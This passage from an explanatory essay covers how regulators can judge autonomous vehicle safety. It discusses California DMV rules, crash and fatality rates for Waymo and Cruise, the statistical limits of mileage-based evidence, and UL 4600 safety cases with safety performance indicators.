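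None of these reports has a threshold at which the DMV must act. But the department now has more ways to respond, such as reducing a company's fleet or restricting where, when and in what weather it drives. Previously it could only suspend or revoke a permit, so when cars from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, blocked emergency vehicles and collided with a fire engine in August 2023, the DMV had to negotiate a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet. The new options make a moderately bad figure more useful, because the DMV can respond to it without suspending a permit.

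### From crash counts to crash rates

Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. California now requires the same reports from every permit holder, and will keep requiring them even if the federal government withdraws its order. According to the Assembly's June 2026 briefing, there were 927 crashes in the previous 12 months. Since 2021 there had been 218 crashes with injuries, seven of them serious, and two deaths.

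Those totals are hard to interpret without the number of miles driven. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) divided crashes by miles for several fleets in San Francisco. Human Uber drivers had 15.5 crashes per million miles, Waymo's driverless cars 14.1, and Cruise's 58.6 or 63.9 depending on the permit. Waymo had driven only about a million miles, so its 95% confidence interval, roughly 8 to 24, is too wide to show whether its cars crashed more or less often than the Uber drivers. Cruise had driven even less, but its rate was about four times the Uber drivers' rate, and a difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

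The new California rules require 50,000 miles of testing at each phase before a company can deploy ordinary cars, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). By the rule of three, 50,000 driverless miles without a crash would rule out only crash rates above 60 per million miles, which is about Cruise's rate. The minimum is therefore enough to expose a very bad system but too short to show that a system drives as well as a person.

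Crash reports also have to be complete. In October 2023 a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. The DMV withdrew Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused its video of the crash before the dragging began. Companies must now keep sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision. This data wouldn't cover what the car does after the collision, so the DMV would need to use its power to ask for more.

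### Waymo and the human baseline

Waymo's researchers have made similar comparisons with far more miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two of these studies, by Kusano and colleagues. Over 7.1 million driverless miles, the rate of crashes with any reported injury was 80% lower than the human benchmark, and the rate of police-reported crashes was 55% lower. In 2025 the team extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, and single-vehicle crashes with injuries were also significantly less frequent than with human drivers.

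Dividing crashes by type is useful to engineers, but each percentage is then based on fewer crashes. Suppose human drivers would have had 100 crashes over the same distance and the fleet had 20. The reduction is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 69% to 88%. If one type accounts for 10 of the expected crashes and 2 of the actual ones, its reduction is also 80%, but the interval is about 28% to 98%. Both intervals treat the human rate as exact, so they understate the uncertainty.

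One objection is that Waymo evaluated its own product. The crash data in the studies come from the federal reports, which makes them easier to check, but the mileage comes from Waymo. Only a very large exaggeration of the mileage could explain the results. If Waymo had overstated its miles by 10%, the true reduction in injury crashes would be 78% instead of 80%. The researchers have more room for judgement in choosing the benchmark.

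*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types in human driving with the mix in driverless operation, using reports from every company. This provides a partial check that needs no mileage data. If the total crash rate halves but intersection crashes fall by 90%, their share of all crashes falls to a fifth of what it was. The actual mix agrees in direction with Waymo's studies on both intersection and single-vehicle crashes. However, a fleet that crashed twice as often in every category would have the same mix as before, so this method can't show that the cars are safer overall.

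Critics also point out that Waymo chooses its roads. A fleet that stays in a few cities and avoids conditions it can't handle isn't comparable with all American drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the researchers adjusted the human benchmark in the 7.1-million-mile study for vehicle type, road type and under-reporting. These adjustments address much of the objection, but they can't account for every difference in routes, such as whether the car detours to avoid a difficult turn.

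People don't report every minor collision to the police, whereas Waymo must report its crashes to NHTSA, so comparing the raw numbers would be unfair to Waymo. But raising the human rate to allow for missing reports also makes Waymo look better, and nobody knows exactly how many are missing. The 80% reduction in injury crashes is much more robust to this uncertainty than the 55% reduction. The adjusted human rate would have to be five times too high for the 80% reduction to disappear, but only about 2.2 times too high for the 55% reduction to disappear.

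Insurance claims offer another way to compare crash rates, and they don't depend on police reports. A study of 25.3 million Waymo miles found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than for human drivers. Compared with people driving new cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were still 86% and 90%, so the age of ordinary cars explains little of the difference. These were liability claims, though, so they mostly count crashes for which somebody held the driver or operator responsible. They may leave out crashes in which a car brakes abruptly and gets hit from behind.

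Which human drivers to compare the cars with is also debatable. The average crash rate includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company rejects comparing its cars only with drivers at their worst and aims for a benchmark based on a "nominal safe driver". Suppose careful drivers have half as many crashes as the average. A fleet with 55% fewer crashes than average would then have only 10% fewer than careful drivers. As with the melanoma software, the choice depends on whom the system replaces. If a robotaxi mainly replaces trips by sober professional drivers, the stricter benchmark makes more sense.

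### Why deaths are too rare for a pass mark

People worry most about deaths, and this is where mileage runs out. Take a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a figure often used for the United States. By the rule of three, the number of miles a fleet must drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is no worse is:

3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

At 9 million miles a year, all the companies testing in California would need about 30 years to drive the required 275 million miles. Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025 and reached 200 million in February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*. At that pace it would have passed 275 million during the summer. That distance is enough only if nobody dies. With one death the requirement rises to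 about 435 million miles, and with two to about 578 million. The human rate includes deaths for which the other driver was to blame, so the fleet's count must include them too.

Like the pass mark for the exam essays, a requirement of 275 million miles with no deaths would reject good systems. Even a fleet with a death rate 80% lower than human drivers' would fail it 45% of the time.

The record may also be out of date by the time it is long enough. If a company drives 15 million miles a month and updates its software monthly, each version covers a distance over which human drivers would be expected to have only 0.16 deaths. A regulator who restarted the count after every update would never have enough miles to judge the death rate, but without restarts, the regulator would be crediting new software with the old software's record.

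Bad results, however, can be informative early. At the human rate, 10 million miles would produce 0.109 deaths on average, and the chance of two or more fatal crashes would be about one in 180. Two fatal crashes in a fleet's first 10 million miles would therefore be strong evidence that it was worse than human drivers. A record of no fatal crashes over that distance would be almost no evidence that it was safer. A threshold on a rare harm is thus more useful for deciding when to stop or restrict a fleet than for deciding whether to approve one.

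For approval, regulators have to use more frequent events. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains that differences in minor collisions can be detected in fewer miles because these collisions happen much more often, and that large differences show up sooner than small ones. Waymo judged 6.1 million miles with safety drivers enough to detect moderate to large differences in the two lowest of its four severity classes. But minor crashes may not track deaths. If a fleet had 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers but each crash was five times as likely to kill someone, its death rate would be no better. Regulators would have to keep checking that relationship as the miles accumulate.

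### Safety cases and safety performance indicators

UL 4600, a voluntary American safety standard for autonomous products, requires the manufacturer to write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The argument breaks the overall claim into smaller ones. The standard does not set pass or fail criteria for safety, as *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (2024) points out. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that the standard also requires safety performance indicators (SPIs), which the manufacturer monitors to check that the argument still holds.

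Each SPI combines a metric and a threshold with a claim. The examples below are invented.

| Claim in the safety case | SPI and threshold | What to investigate after a breach |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects pedestrians in time to stop | At most one late detection per 10,000 miles | Sensors and the software that recognises people |
| The car doesn't brake for objects that aren't there | At most one phantom braking event per 5,000 miles | False detections |
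| Remote staff answer emergency calls promptly | At least 99% of calls answered within 30 seconds | Staffing and phone lines |
| Pedestrians behave as they did in the test area | No more than twice as many crossings away from junctions | Whether the tests still represent the streets |

A higher crash rate shows that something is wrong, but a breached SPI also shows which part of the argument has failed. During the San Francisco power cut, the third indicator would have shown a problem with remote support even if no car had hit anything. The fourth concerns the streets rather than the car, so if it is breached, the company has to reconsider its test results even though the software hasn't changed.

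SPIs also reduce the rare-event problem. Suppose a company wants no more than one pedestrian collision per 10 million miles, and estimates that one late detection in 1,000 ends in a collision. It can then allow one late detection per 10,000 miles. To support that limit, it needs to drive 30,000 miles without a late detection, compared with 30 million miles without a collision.

The shortcut depends on the estimate of one in 1,000. If the true figure is one in 100, a fleet that just meets its SPI will hit ten times as many pedestrians as the company's target allows. Ratiu and colleagues found that published examples of SPIs often leave the link to safety implicit, and they propose "meta-SPIs" to monitor whether the indicators perform as expected. Here, a meta-SPI could compare the number of collisions predicted from the SPI with the actual number. Ratiu and colleagues describe their argument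 pattern as initial work, so their paper is better evidence of how SPIs should work than of how well they work in practice.

The metric can also fail, because a pedestrian whom the car never detects won't count as a late detection unless someone finds the person in the recordings. For a claim about perception, UL 4600 requires at least the rates of missed and "ghost" objects, according to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), which examined a draft of the standard.

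Engineers can readily accept this method because they choose indicators that fit their own design. Regulators have more reason for caution, since the company also decides what "safe" means. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that UL 4600 makes whoever creates the safety case responsible for that definition. The standard lists many hazards to consider, but an SPI can't warn of a failure that nobody included in the safety case. If Cruise's safety case had contained no claim about detecting a person under the car, no SPI would have covered the dragging.

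California now requires every application for a testing permit to include a description of a safety case, which the DMV may ask outside experts to review. The DMV doesn't prescribe UL 4600, because it recognises that no single standard covers automated driving. It also asks companies to summarise their evidence rather than submit all of it, since the full evidence can be long and highly technical. This keeps the review manageable, but the DMV may not learn which thresholds a company has set or when the company breaches them.

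The DMV could ask each company to link its monthly reports to its safety case. For immobilisations, the company would state which claim in the safety case they test, the rate it expects, and the rate at which it would restrict its own fleet. Engineers would still choose the indicators, and an official who saw the rate double would know which claim to ask about.
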